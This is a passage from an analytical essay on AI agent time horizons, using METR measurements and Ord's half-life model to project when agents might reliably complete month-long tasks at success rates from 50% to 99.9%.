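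### Marcus and the 50% bar

Marcus objected to the 50% bar in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. He also rejected the claim that the model had "broken" the graph, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the model at 50% success but still had plenty to measure it at 80%.

METR's suite could measure horizons of up to 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, 3.1 hours, is well within that range, but its 50% horizon is beyond it. For the newest models, 80% trends are therefore based on firmer data than 50% trends. Malo and colleagues used an 80% trend to project their September 2028 date for month-long tasks.

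METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly, as Ord explains. This justifies the choice for measurement, but someone who wants to hand over a project and leave needs a higher success rate.

Users need less reliability when an agent's work is easy to check. If failures were independent and easy to spot, two attempts at a task with a 46% success rate would produce at least one good result 71% of the time, and three attempts 84%. But agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so extra attempts help less than this. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

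Even so, OpenAI's researchers find their unreliable agents very useful. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Marcus's objection applies most strongly to work that no knowledgeable person reviews.

### How much later is a reliable one-month agent?

With no measurements above 80%, an estimate has to come from a model of why agents fail. In Ord's half-life model, with its constant failure rate, success halves with each added horizon length:

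chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ln p / ln 0.5

An agent's time horizon at 80% success is about a third of its horizon at 50% success, falling to about a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by roughly ten.

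The table applies these fractions to three existing one-month projections. Its columns use METR's reported rate from November 2026, Malo and colleagues' trend since 2023, and the central estimate in METR's 2025 paper.

| Success rate on work-month tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | April 2027 | September 2027 | mid-2029 |
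| 80% | October 2027 | April 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 90% | February 2028 | September 2028 | early 2031 |
| 99% | February 2029 | November 2029 | early 2033 |
| 99.9% | February 2030 | January 2031 | end of 2034 |

Going from a 50% to a 99% success rate takes about six doublings, which is under two years at the fastest doubling rate and three and a half years at the slowest.

The measurements suggest that these dates are somewhat too early. The model predicts a 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon. The measured ratio was four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between five and six for Claude Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is unreliable. Malo and colleagues' measured trend therefore reaches 80% success on month-long tasks five months after the date calculated using Ord's fraction.

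OpenAI's figures depart further from the model. Its longer bracket covers tasks exactly twice as long as the shorter one, so the model predicts that the success rate on the longer tasks will be the square of the rate on the shorter ones. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. In March, the model predicts 5% on the longer tasks, and the actual rate was 13%.

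Ord anticipated this kind of departure. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, agents fail most of the risky ones early, and the tasks that remain are safer, so average success falls more slowly with length. Agents will then occasionally complete very long tasks sooner than the model predicts, but high reliability will come later. On a logistic curve with the gap seen for Claude Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon is about one three-hundredth of the 50% horizon. In the fastest column of the table, this would move the 99% date from February 2029 to October 2029.

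People don't meet such a standard on METR's tasks either. About half of human attempts succeeded on tasks of around an hour and a half. If the failure rate were constant, only 0.4% would succeed at 12 hours (Ord gives 6.25%, the value for six hours), but more than 20% did. People may be better than agents at noticing and repairing their mistakes, or the average may combine strong engineers with weak ones. If people are better at repairing mistakes and agents learn to do the same, the agents' 99% horizon could catch up faster than any of these dates imply.
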